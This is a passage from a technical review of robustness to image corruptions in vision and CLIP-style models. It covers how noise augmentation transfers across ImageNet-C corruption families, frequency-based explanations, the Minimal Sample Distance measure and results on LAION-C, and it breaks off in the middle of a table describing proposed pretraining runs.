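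All of these tests used distorted images, so they don't show whether the student still handled clean ones. The student never received a clean image during distillation or fine-tuning, so the loss didn't reward good performance on them. The student also can't classify images zero-shot, because DINO has no text encoder. Using a frozen CLIP model as the teacher would fix that, as it did for Liu and colleagues.

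Alexis and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each type of distortion and tested it on that same type. The distilled encoders still outperformed the supervised baseline at distortion strengths beyond those used in training. Alexis and colleagues leave training a single model to handle mixed or unknown distortions to future work.

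## Do the gains carry over to corruptions not used in training?

In use, a model will also receive inputs with corruptions that were not in its training, and its performance on them should depend on how closely they resemble the ones that were. Researchers could test a model trained on mild Gaussian noise against stronger Gaussian noise, shot noise (also in the noise family) or fog. Because fog has little in common with noise, a good score on shot noise is weak evidence that the model will perform well on fog.

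Training on all 15 of ImageNet-C's corruptions would leave no unfamiliar ones to test. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, rule this out in their definition. For a set of corruptions 𝒞 and a classifier f whose training data contain none of them, corruption robustness is

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{C}}\big[P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big]$$

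where x is a clean test image and y its label. A CLIP-style model can hardly meet the condition even without augmentation, since the web is full of blurred and compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that ImageNet-C is no longer unfamiliar to models trained at that scale. The best-controlled experiments on transfer used supervised classifiers.

### Gaussian noise in training, corruption by corruption

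Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with Gaussian noise. They drew σ for each image at random between 0 and 0.4. These are its accuracies on ImageNet-C's corruptions, averaged over the five severities, next to those of a network trained without noise:

| Test corruption | Trained without noise | Trained with noise | Change |
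|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | +27.2 |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% | +28.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% | +28.4 |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% | +13.0 |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% | +9.0 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% | +7.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 46.8% | 51.6% | +4.8 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% | +3.1 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 33.0% | +1.4 |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% | +0.2 |
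| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% | −6.0 |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% | −6.2 |

Results on shot and impulse noise improved as much as those on Gaussian noise itself, so the gains carried over almost completely within the noise family. Excluding Gaussian noise, the average across corruptions rose from 45.0% to 52.6%, but shot and impulse noise accounted for about two thirds of that gain. The other nine corruptions improved by only 3.0 points on average. Software problems prevented tests on motion blur, snow and frost.

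Accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.7 points, so a general loss of accuracy doesn't fully explain the six-point drops on fog and contrast. The drop was far larger on CIFAR-10-C, where a network trained with noise of σ up to 0.1 scored 19.4% on the most severe contrast change, compared with 85.7% for a network trained without noise and 10% for guessing.

Even the gain on Gaussian noise depended heavily on whether the test images had been compressed. The table gives results for corruptions applied in memory. When Ford and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C files, which are lightly compressed JPEGs, the gain on Gaussian noise shrank from 27.2 points to 3.7. At severity 5, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% in memory to 10% on the files, although people can barely see the difference between the two versions. The network had apparently learned to cope with noise that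 is independent from pixel to pixel, and compression makes neighbouring pixels depend on each other. This is a reason for CLIP-style pretraining to compress some of the noisy images after adding the noise, as cameras and websites do.

Other supervised experiments also found more transfer between related corruptions than between unrelated ones, though not always much. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on a few ImageNet-C corruptions at a time and found that each model was robust only to the corruptions it was trained on, with some exceptions. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) cites earlier evidence that training on camera-shake blur helps with defocus blur, and vice versa. According to *Robust Weight Signatures* (2023), training on one corruption tends to help with others in its group but can reduce robustness to other groups.

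Holding out a single corruption can therefore make transfer look better than it is. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on all available corruptions except one and tested them on that one. Accuracy on held-out impulse noise rose from 54.3% to 90.2%, but the training images still included shot and speckle noise. Fog and brightness had little room to improve, and accuracy rose from 90.0% to 90.6% when fog was held out and fell from 94.9% to 94.1% when brightness was.

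In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) trained teacher networks on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, then used the teachers to make student networks more robust without showing the students any corrupted images. They tested the students on speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation, the four extra corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich, one per family. With teachers trained on CIFAR-10 and students on CIFAR-100, the students' average accuracy over clean and corrupted images rose by 4.5 points. But each of the four corruptions belongs to a family that the teachers had trained on.

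### Why noise training can hurt on fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues explain the worse results on fog and contrast in terms of image frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly, so noise hides fine detail first. If a coarse pattern has a strength of 10 and a fine one 0.5, noise with a strength of 1 at every frequency hides the fine pattern but leaves the coarse one clear. Training on such images teaches the model to rely on coarse patterns, which fog disturbs.

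To place a corruption C on this scale, Yin and colleagues measured the share of its energy at high frequencies:

$$h(C)=\frac{\|H(C(x)-x)\|^2}{\|C(x)-x\|^2}$$

Here C(x) − x is the change that the corruption makes to image x, and the filter H keeps only the high frequencies. Gaussian noise has a high share, while fog and contrast have low ones. The reason is easy to see for contrast. Reducing contrast to a fraction γ around a mean brightness m gives

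$$C(x)=m+\gamma(x-m),\qquad C(x)-x=-(1-\gamma)(x-m)$$

The change is a fainter negative of the picture itself, so it has the picture's own frequencies, which are mostly low.

Experiments by Yin and colleagues support this account. When they added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier made less than half as many errors as the one trained on Gaussian noise. They also trained a classifier behind a filter that removed fine detail, which forced it to use coarse patterns. The filter raised accuracy from 84.6% to 90.6% on defocus blur but lowered it from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. Since this classifier never trained on noise, relying on coarse patterns seems to be enough to cause the trade-off.

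Frequency doesn't explain everything, though. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on "fog noise", low-frequency random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. Accuracy on real fog fell at every severity, and at the highest it dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a model can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because so much of the content of natural images is there.

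Another possible cause is that fog and low contrast make the picture itself fainter, which added noise does not. At a tenth of the original contrast, a brightness change of 0.3 at an edge shrinks to 0.03. A model trained on noise with σ = 0.1 may have learned to treat such small changes as noise. Ford and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy under contrast changes was 92.2% without noise in training, 58.9% with σ up to 0.1 and 41.5% with σ up to 0.4. The strongest noise also hurt accuracy on most other corruptions, but by less.

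More varied augmentation can avoid the trade-off. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an automatic search chose for clean accuracy. Training with the remaining transformations raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 90% to 95% for fog, from 82% to 95% for contrast and from 54% to 86% for impulse noise. Accuracy fell only for pixelation, from 73% to 71%. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) also reports that combining different kinds of random noise improved robustness to most corruptions other than noise.

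### Minimal Sample Distance

Frequency is only one way in which an augmentation can resemble a corruption. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, developed a more general measure. They took a classifier trained with only standard augmentation and used its last hidden layer to turn an image x into a feature vector f̂(x). They then described a transformation t, such as a particular blur, by the average change it makes to these features:

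$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two transformations are similar if they move the features by similar amounts in similar directions. To compare a whole augmentation scheme with a corruption, Mintun and colleagues drew a large sample A of transformations from the scheme and measured the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest one:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

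This is the Minimal Sample Distance (MSD). Suppose the features have two dimensions, blur moves them by (0, 4) and noise moves them by (4, 0). A scheme that uses blur 90% of the time and noise 10% of the time moves them by (0.4, 3.6) on average, which is 5.1 away from noise. The scheme's MSD to noise is 0, because its samples include noise.

The minimum is a better guide than the average because a model needs only a few relevant examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. A broad augmentation scheme can therefore cover many corruptions without using any of them often.

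The test of MSD on CIFAR-10-C used 512 augmentation schemes, one for each subset of nine common transformations. The rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness.

Part of this correlation may come from variety alone. Adding a transformation to a scheme can only bring its nearest sample closer to a test corruption, and it may also improve the classifier for reasons unrelated to similarity. But the benefits were specific to certain corruptions. Overlaying copies of an image shifted sideways produces an effect like motion blur, and schemes that did this came closer to motion blur but hardly any closer to impulse noise. In a separate test on motion blur, geometric transformations reduced errors and colour changes did not. So removing the exact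 test corruptions from training, as many papers do, doesn't make a test independent of the training.

### Results on ImageNet-C̄

Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C̄, a benchmark of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They made 30 candidates from common image filters and noise patterns and chose the ten whose effects on the features were furthest from ImageNet-C's. They matched the severities so that a ResNet-50 trained without special augmentation made about as many errors on the new benchmark as on the old one.

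The gains below are reductions in error compared with that ordinary ResNet-50, in percentage points:

| Augmentation | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of the image, and AugMix overlays several differently transformed copies of it. Both improved results on ImageNet-C by about the same amount, but Patch Gaussian kept an eighth of its gain on the new corruptions, while AugMix kept more than half. AugMix combined with DeepAugment, which alters an image's representation inside a network, also kept more than half of its gain.

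Results for single corruptions varied widely. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error on blue noise from 68.6% to 34.9%. No method reduced the error on either sparkle corruption by more than 2.4 points. Patch Gaussian increased the error on brown noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, as the frequency explanation would predict.

Five other networks whose robustness didn't come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent drop on ImageNet-C̄. This supports the explanation that the gains from augmentation were smaller there because the corruptions were less similar to the training augmentations.

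### What should carry over to CLIP-style models

The physical part of the argument doesn't depend on the training loss, because fog changes the same image frequencies whether a model learns from labels or captions. A CLIP-style encoder trained on one corruption will probably transfer best to corruptions that move its embeddings in similar directions.

Bao and colleagues' simplified model assumes that each corruption adds its own shift to the image embeddings, shared across images. This is close to what Mintun and colleagues measure with f(t). Suppose training on noise removes everything in the direction of the noise shift, and the fog shift has a cosine similarity κ with it. Ignoring the rescaling to length 1, a fraction 1 − κ² of the fog shift's squared length remains, which is 19% at κ = 0.9 and 99% at κ = 0.1. Researchers could measure these similarities in an existing CLIP encoder with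 little compute and use them to predict transfer, but the similarities might differ in an encoder pretrained from scratch on corrupted images.

We need a direct test to know whether noise training would also hurt CLIP-style models on fog and contrast. Web images already include fog, and some captions mention it, so the contrastive loss favors an encoder that represents fog. Captions can also depend on fine detail, such as lettering on a sign, more than ImageNet's object classes do. That could keep the encoder from relying too heavily on coarse patterns, or it could make noise training more harmful to performance on clean images.

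Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training, which uses small changes designed to fool the model, helped CIFAR-10 classifiers on noise and blur but hurt them on fog and contrast. This pattern may not hold for CLIP. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tested adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders inside models that write image captions. The performance of these models fell by more than 50% on noise, blur, fog, snow and frost, and the original CLIP encoder did best on every corruption. The paper suggests that fine-tuning damaged what CLIP had learned in pretraining. If so, pretraining from scratch with the same images might not do the same damage.

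In Ramos and colleagues' pretraining runs, colour changes, greyscale and blur also reduced sensitivity to mild JPEG compression. But no test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to hold out whole corruption families while training a CLIP-style model. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) comes closest in design. Its CLIP models were trained from scratch with a whole visual domain, such as sketches or clip art, left out of the training images. More varied training domains improved robustness with all the image encoders tested, but the scores depended heavily on the encoder. On sketches left out of training, a ResNet-50 scored 31.8 and a small vision transformer scored 8.2, so a transfer result from one encoder may not apply to another.

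### A protocol with held-out families

A similar experiment for corruptions would need these pretraining runs:

1. Train one model without added corruptions.
2. Train one model with corruptions from all families.
3. For each family, train a model with corruptions from all the others.

ImageNet-C has four families of corruptions, so this requires six runs. All six should use the same image-caption pairs, encoder, number of steps and ordinary augmentations. The five runs with corruptions should also corrupt the same share of images. Otherwise, leaving out a family would also reduce the total amount of corruption, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

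For each corruption c, let A₀ be the accuracy without added corruptions, A₁ the accuracy with all families in training, and A₋ the accuracy when c's family is left out. The share of the gain that transfers is

$$T_c=\frac{A_{-}-A_0}{A_1-A_0}$$

Suppose accuracy on fog is 50% without corruptions in training, 60% with all families and 52% with the weather family left out. Then T is 0.2, so a fifth of the gain came from other families. If the model without weather scored only 47%, T would be −0.3. Pogoncheff and Beyeler use almost the same formula but set negative values to 0, which would make harm from augmentation look like no effect. The accuracies should also be reported, because T is unstable when A₁ and A₀ are close.

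ImageNet-C's families do not always group similar corruptions together. Fog is in the weather family and contrast is in the digital family, but both lower the image's contrast, so the experiment should hold them out together. Frosted glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, and Mintun and colleagues found that it behaved more like noise than blur for the augmentations they compared. Their distance measure could help form better groups before training. For the families used in training, the same runs could also measure transfer to stronger corruption by training on severity levels 1 to 3 and testing on levels 4 and 5.

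Choosing the corruption probability or severity based on test results would undermine the experiment. Mintun and colleagues recommend separate validation and test sets with dissimilar corruptions. They consider Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruptions too similar to ImageNet-C for this. One option is to tune on some of the training families and keep ImageNet-C̄ for the final test.

Web data limit how strictly researchers can hold out a family of corruptions, because removing fog from the augmentations, for example, doesn't remove foggy photographs from the training set. Comparing runs on the same data is still fair, but it measures what augmentation adds to the web images, not how the model handles corruptions absent from its training data.

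The results should list clean accuracy alongside accuracy on each corruption, because an average can hide a large drop on one of them. When Ford and colleagues added weak noise to the training of a CIFAR-10 network, its average accuracy rose from 76.3% to 81.2%, but its accuracy under contrast changes fell by 33 points. Small differences on one corruption should also be checked with repeated runs. In Mintun and colleagues' five runs with Patch Gaussian, the error on blue noise had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

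## Corruption augmentation compared with larger and more diverse data

A developer who wants a CLIP-style model to handle noise or blur can corrupt the training images or gather more images. More images can improve the model in general, and some will already be noisy or blurred. If web data contains enough of these, corruption augmentation may add little.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The number of samples seen counts an image each time training uses it, while the number of unique images counts it once. Training for 32 epochs, or full passes, on 25 million images gives 800 million samples seen. Two epochs on 400 million images give the same number and take about the same compute. If both datasets are instead used for 32 epochs, training on the larger one takes 16 times the compute, and any gain could come from the longer training.

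When the number of training samples is fixed, a larger dataset adds variety to the noisy images but doesn't increase how often the model trains on them. Suppose that 1% of web images are visibly noisy and that training covers 3.2 billion samples. Then 32 million samples are noisy, whether the dataset has 100 million images shown 32 times each or 400 million shown eight times each. The larger dataset contains four million different noisy images instead of one million. Adding noise to a random tenth of the samples would raise the number of noisy samples to about 350 million.

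A dataset's diversity and caption quality can change while its size stays the same. Replacing half of a set of holiday photographs with product pictures and scanned documents changes the kinds of images in the set, and perhaps the share that are damaged. Rewriting the captions can change their quality without changing the images.

*Scaling (Down) CLIP* (Li, Xie and Cubuk, 2024) separated some of these factors by pretraining CLIP-style models from scratch on subsets of WebLI, Google's collection of web images. The full English set has about 3.4 billion pairs. When every model was trained on 3.4 billion samples, counting repeats, larger subsets gave higher zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. But for encoders that need about as much compute as a ViT-B/32, using more than 400 million images brought no significant benefit.

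They also ranked the pairs by how similar the image and text were. After one pass over its training data, a ViT-B/32 trained on the top 40% had higher ImageNet accuracy than one trained on all the pairs, despite training on less than half as many samples. When the number of samples was equal, the top 40% still gave the best ImageNet accuracy, while the top 80% was best for matching images with captions.

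A filter of this kind could reduce robustness. In the earlier three-caption example, corruption lowered an image's similarity with its own caption from 0.30 to 0.23. A filter with a cut-off of 0.25 would keep the clean image and discard the corrupted one.

The encoder also has to be the same in every run. Li and colleagues found that larger vision transformers were more accurate on most natural shifts than smaller ones with the same ImageNet accuracy. The test classes have to be the same too, because telling a dog from a boat in fog is much easier than choosing among 1,000 categories.

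### Damaged images in web data

*LAION-C* gives several kinds of evidence that web datasets already contain damage like ImageNet-C's. The simplest is a search of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of the corruptions and related ideas. The search easily found similar pictures for all four families of corruption. This shows that such pictures exist, but not how common or how badly damaged they are.

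A more quantitative comparison uses FID, the statistical distance mentioned earlier for generated pictures. An encoder turns the images of each dataset into feature vectors, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂. The distance is

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

LAION-C is a new benchmark with deliberately artificial distortions. It is further from LAION's web data than ImageNet-C is, with an FID of about 70 compared with about 40, computed on features from a CLIP-trained ViT-B.

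FID compares whole populations, so it doesn't show whether web data contains enough damaged pictures to learn from. If 1% of 400 million web images are noisy, the model has four million noisy pictures to train on, but a test set of only noisy pictures could still have a large FID from the web data. Mintun and colleagues' work on augmentation suggests that the nearest training examples matter more than the average, and FID doesn't measure them. Both distances also include any difference between LAION and ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the FID from LAION to clean ImageNet images would be a useful baseline.

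The remaining evidence is that models score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, even when both use the same 16 broad classes. I would put little weight on this as evidence about familiarity, because LAION-C's distortion strengths were chosen to make it hard. The highest level was tuned so that either people or a ViT-B would do no better than chance, and at that level the "stickers" distortion hides about 92% of the object.

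### Scores of 58 models on LAION-C

The LAION-C evaluation covered 58 vision models, many of them pretrained on web data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, the models' average accuracy stayed near or above 60% as severity rose. On LAION-C, the average was much lower, and accuracy varied far more between models. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs rank in the same order on both.

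These are some of the individual results, averaged over all six distortions and five strengths:

| Model | Training before ImageNet | Clean ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | Masked images, 30 million | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million pairs | 88.3% | 57.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 47.1% |
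| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 81.2% | 19.9% |

The best of 19 human participants scored 55.2%, and the average was 47.0%. The clean column uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the LAION-C column only 16, so the difference between their scores is meaningless.

The table gives no evidence that the number of training pairs determines robustness to unfamiliar damage. OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 is larger than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and was trained on about five times as many pairs, but the two scored nearly the same. The supervised ViT-B/16 beat OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 by 10.7 points with almost the same clean accuracy, although its labelled dataset has only about 14 million images. Neither comparison is controlled, however. For example, the ViT-B/16 uses smaller patches, which may account for much of its lead.

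A fine-tuning test checked whether the distorted images still contained enough information to classify. It used the OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 from the table, which had already been through ImageNet fine-tuning, and trained it further on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six LAION-C distortions. Accuracy on the 16 classes changed as follows:

| Distortion | What it does to the image | Before | After |
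|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as short, bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternating squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
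| Stickers | Pastes on patches of other pictures | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | Leaves the image clean | 99.8% | 99.2% |

At the highest strength, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0% on vertical lines and from 14.7% to 47.7% on mosaics. For shapes and stickers, the paper's figures by strength don't average to its overall starting accuracy, so the gains on those two are less certain.

The test shows that a suitably trained network could still recognise most of the distorted images. It also suggests that a small amount of targeted data can help a lot. The model scored 51.2% on vertical lines after pretraining on two billion web pairs, and 93.6% after further training on a few hundred thousand distorted images. More web images would be unlikely to produce the same gain if almost none of them contain this kind of distortion.

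But the model trained on the exact distortions in the test, so the gains aren't evidence that it would improve on others. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, but this is a weak test of the damage from fine-tuning, because 16 broad classes are very easy for this model. Accuracy across 1,000 classes, or on new classes described only in text, could have fallen further.

### Zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-C

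*LAION-C* takes it as given that CLIP does much better than ImageNet-trained models on benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, and suggests exposure to similar damage as the reason. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, found no such advantage. They compared OpenAI's zero-shot CLIP models with standard ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture, on all 15 corruptions and five severities:

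| Encoder | Standard: clean | Standard: ImageNet-C | CLIP: clean | CLIP: ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 39.2% | 59.9% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 44.1% | 62.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 50.8% | 63.4% | 40.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 60.1% | 68.4% | 43.9% |

CLIP had lower accuracy than the standard models in 59 of the 60 combinations of encoder and corruption, all except snow with the ViT-B/32. Much of the gap is already present on clean images, where the standard models benefit from training on ImageNet's own categories. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared effective robustness, which adjusts for clean accuracy, and found it similar for the two groups.

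The conflict with *LAION-C* remains whether we compare absolute accuracy or effective robustness. On ImageNet-C, zero-shot CLIP was behind on absolute accuracy and roughly level on effective robustness, so it had no advantage on either measure.

Fine-tuning is a more likely explanation. The CLIP-style models with individual scores in the LAION-C evaluation were all fine-tuned on ImageNet labels and reached 85 to 89% accuracy on clean images, while OpenAI's zero-shot models reached 60 to 71% in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Learning the test's categories should raise accuracy on corrupted images as well as clean ones, even if the encoder's sensitivity to noise stays the same.

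The LAION-C evaluation doesn't prove that fine-tuning is the cause, though, because it also included larger encoders and later pretraining datasets. Encoder size alone can reverse a comparison. CLIP's ResNet50x16, a much larger version of its ResNet-50, reached 41.4% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for the standard ResNet-50, even though its clean accuracy was more than five points lower. Scoring one CLIP-style model on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-C before and after ImageNet fine-tuning would give a clearer answer.

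The papers also disagree about what CLIP's pretraining data contained. Wang and colleagues suspect that synthetic shifts are hard for CLIP because its training data lacks such images. They used CLIP features to find and remove test images that closely resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a public Flickr collection that overlaps with CLIP's data. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2, a newly gathered version of the ImageNet test set, but rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have the texture of paintings.

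This is compatible with LAION containing noisy and blurred photographs. Web data can include many grainy pictures without containing close copies of particular test images, and Stylized ImageNet isn't a test of noise or blur.

JPEG compression is a better test of whether web exposure helps, because the web contains a huge number of JPEGs. With all four encoders, CLIP was further behind the standard model on compressed images than on clean ones. For the ViT-B/16, the gap was 19.6 points under JPEG compression, 15.8 on clean images and only 10.0 in fog. So web exposure has not made CLIP especially good at handling compression. This evidence isn't decisive, because ImageNet's photographs also come from the web, and ImageNet-C compresses images far more than most websites do. Still, I think it weakens the idea that a model trained on web data doesn't need corruption augmentation.

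### Diversity and captions

There is good evidence that the kinds of images in the training data matter more for robustness to natural shifts than the number of images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* cites earlier experiments in which training on random subsets of a dataset changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. It also reports two tests of whether CLIP's robustness comes from its captions instead.

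One test used 463,622 ImageNet photographs with their original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr. A CLIP-style model learned from the text, and a classifier with the same image encoder learned from class labels. On most natural shifts, both models followed the same trend between standard and shifted accuracy. Neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP, so captions alone don't produce it.

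The other test used YFCC15M, the 15 million Flickr pairs mentioned earlier. A ViT-B/16 first learned from the images without text, then trained as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under natural shifts, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model. It used almost no language but had about the same effective robustness as CLIP.

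Captions did affect overall accuracy. In the ImageNet experiment, adding descriptions and tags to the titles raised zero-shot accuracy from 26.2% to 31.5%, with almost the same training images. Replacing this text with "a photo of a" and the class name raised accuracy to 50.5%. But the model trained on these template captions stayed on much the same trend, so its effective robustness didn't improve.

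Augmentation alone did little to improve robustness to natural shifts. In the experiments, SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which learn by matching augmented views of an image, had little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. This fits the view that new kinds of image are needed.

This result may not carry over to common corruptions. A program can blur a sharp photograph, but it can't easily create a realistic photograph of a chair in an unfamiliar kind of house. So augmentation should be a much better substitute for data for blur than for most natural shifts.

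*Quality Not Quantity* (2022) studies how dataset design affects CLIP's robustness. Mixing data sources can make corrupted images rarer in training. For example, if 4% of the images in a 100-million-image source are noisy, adding 300 million clean images from elsewhere lowers the share to 1%. With the number of training samples held fixed, the model then trains on noisy images only a quarter as often, even though the dataset is larger and more diverse.

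### Dataset quality at low resolution

Small, pixelated pictures are common on the web, so they are a natural case for comparing pretraining datasets. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 image encoders from 10 families of vision-language models on 15 datasets. They shrank the test images to as little as 16 × 16 pixels, then enlarged them to the size each encoder expected. This resembles ImageNet-C's pixelation but can be far more severe.

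One of their measures is relative robustness, the share of its full-resolution accuracy that a model keeps at n × n pixels:

$$\gamma_n=\frac{A_n}{A_{\mathrm{full}}}$$

This isn't the relative robustness that Taori and colleagues defined, which is a difference in accuracy. It can also flatter a very poor model. One model scored 2.7% on a test with about 100 types of aircraft and 1% at 16 × 16 pixels, which is no better than guessing, but its γ was still 37%. Pathak and colleagues therefore multiply γ by a factor that approaches zero when full-resolution accuracy is close to chance:

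$$\Gamma_n=\gamma_n\left(1-e^{-200\,(A_{\mathrm{full}}-A_{\mathrm{chance}})^2}\right)$$

For the aircraft example, this reduces the figure from 37% to about 2%. They then combine the 15 datasets, weighting them so that the model ranking also reflects unusual datasets.

Pathak and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust, but that the size of the pretraining dataset correlated only weakly with robustness. SigLIP, trained on 10 billion image-text pairs, was less robust than some models trained on far fewer. Models trained on DataComp-1B were generally more robust than those trained on LAION-2B, even though DataComp-1B has over 500 million fewer pairs. They conclude that the quality of the pretraining data matters more than its quantity.

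The comparison between DataComp and LAION is suggestive, but "quality" could refer to several differences between them. The datasets differ in both images and captions, and one may have more small pictures. Pathak and colleagues also tested released models, which can differ in training length and recipe as well as in data. Their results make it unlikely that dataset size alone determines robustness to low resolution, but they don't show which changes to a dataset would improve it.

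In contrast to collecting more data, their own remedy keeps the pretrained encoder frozen and adds small trainable vectors to its layers. As in the consistency methods described earlier, a contrastive loss matches the embeddings of low-resolution images to the frozen encoder's embeddings of the originals. Training used about 210,000 synthetic images made from 7,000 captions.

For a MetaCLIP ViT-B/16 pretrained on 2.5 billion pairs, this training raised average accuracy at 16 × 16 pixels from 23.4% to 30.2%. The gain was smaller for a stronger model, EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, which rose from 28.1% to 31.3%. Average accuracy at full resolution fell by 1.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. The training came after pretraining and covered the same kind of damage as the test. Even so, the models still had trouble with low resolution after pretraining on billions of web pairs, and training on a far smaller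 targeted dataset reduced the problem.

### Ordinary augmentation as a substitute for images

Li and colleagues measured how many images ordinary augmentation could replace in pretraining from scratch. They trained a ViT-B/32 on four subsets of WebLI for 30 epochs. The plain CLIP runs only resized the images, while the augmented runs used random crops and flips, RandAugment, or a stronger version called Stacked RandAugment.

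All three methods improved zero-shot accuracy. With Stacked RandAugment, a model trained on 25 million images did about as well as plain CLIP trained on 50 million. If both ran for the full 30 epochs, the augmented model also processed half as many samples, 750 million instead of 1.5 billion. When the number of samples was equal, augmentation helped most on natural variants of ImageNet, especially sketches and artistic renditions.

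Augmentation lowered accuracy when the model saw each image only once. This makes sense if augmentation helps mainly by stopping the model from memorising repeated images, since a single pass has no repeats and altering the images only makes them harder to match with their captions. The factor of two therefore depends on how often training repeats the data, and it shouldn't be applied to a run that goes through billions of pairs once.

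Corruption augmentation might behave differently in a single pass, because it can supply a kind of image that the data lacks. Li and colleagues' tests don't settle this, because they covered ImageNet, its natural variants and matching images with captions in MSCOCO, but not common corruptions. Bolya and colleagues found that augmentation added 0.7 points with data and compute held fixed, but that gain doesn't measure performance on common corruptions either.

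Supervised classifiers provide a more direct comparison between augmentation and additional data. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) built four test sets of real changes in images, including artistic style, blurriness, camera operation and geographic location. Models trained with their new augmentation method outperformed models pretrained with 1,000 times as much labelled data.

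This shows that well-chosen changes to existing images can help far more than adding a large number of new ones. But the advantage depended on the type of shift. Some methods consistently helped when texture or fine detail changed, but not with some other shifts, such as geography. No method that Hendrycks and colleagues tested helped with every shift. Noise and blur change fine detail, so augmentation should have its largest advantage over extra data on those corruptions. Still, the factor of 1,000 for supervised classifiers can't be used to estimate the factor for CLIP-style models, whose web data is already more varied.

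### A matched comparison for CLIP-style pretraining

A direct comparison could use the following runs, each with the same encoders, the same batch size and 3.2 billion samples. A, B, C and D are different sources of image-caption pairs.

| Run | Unique images | Sources | Captions | Added corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 million | A | Original | No |
| Augmentation | 100 million | A | Original | Yes |
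| Size | 400 million | A | Original | No |
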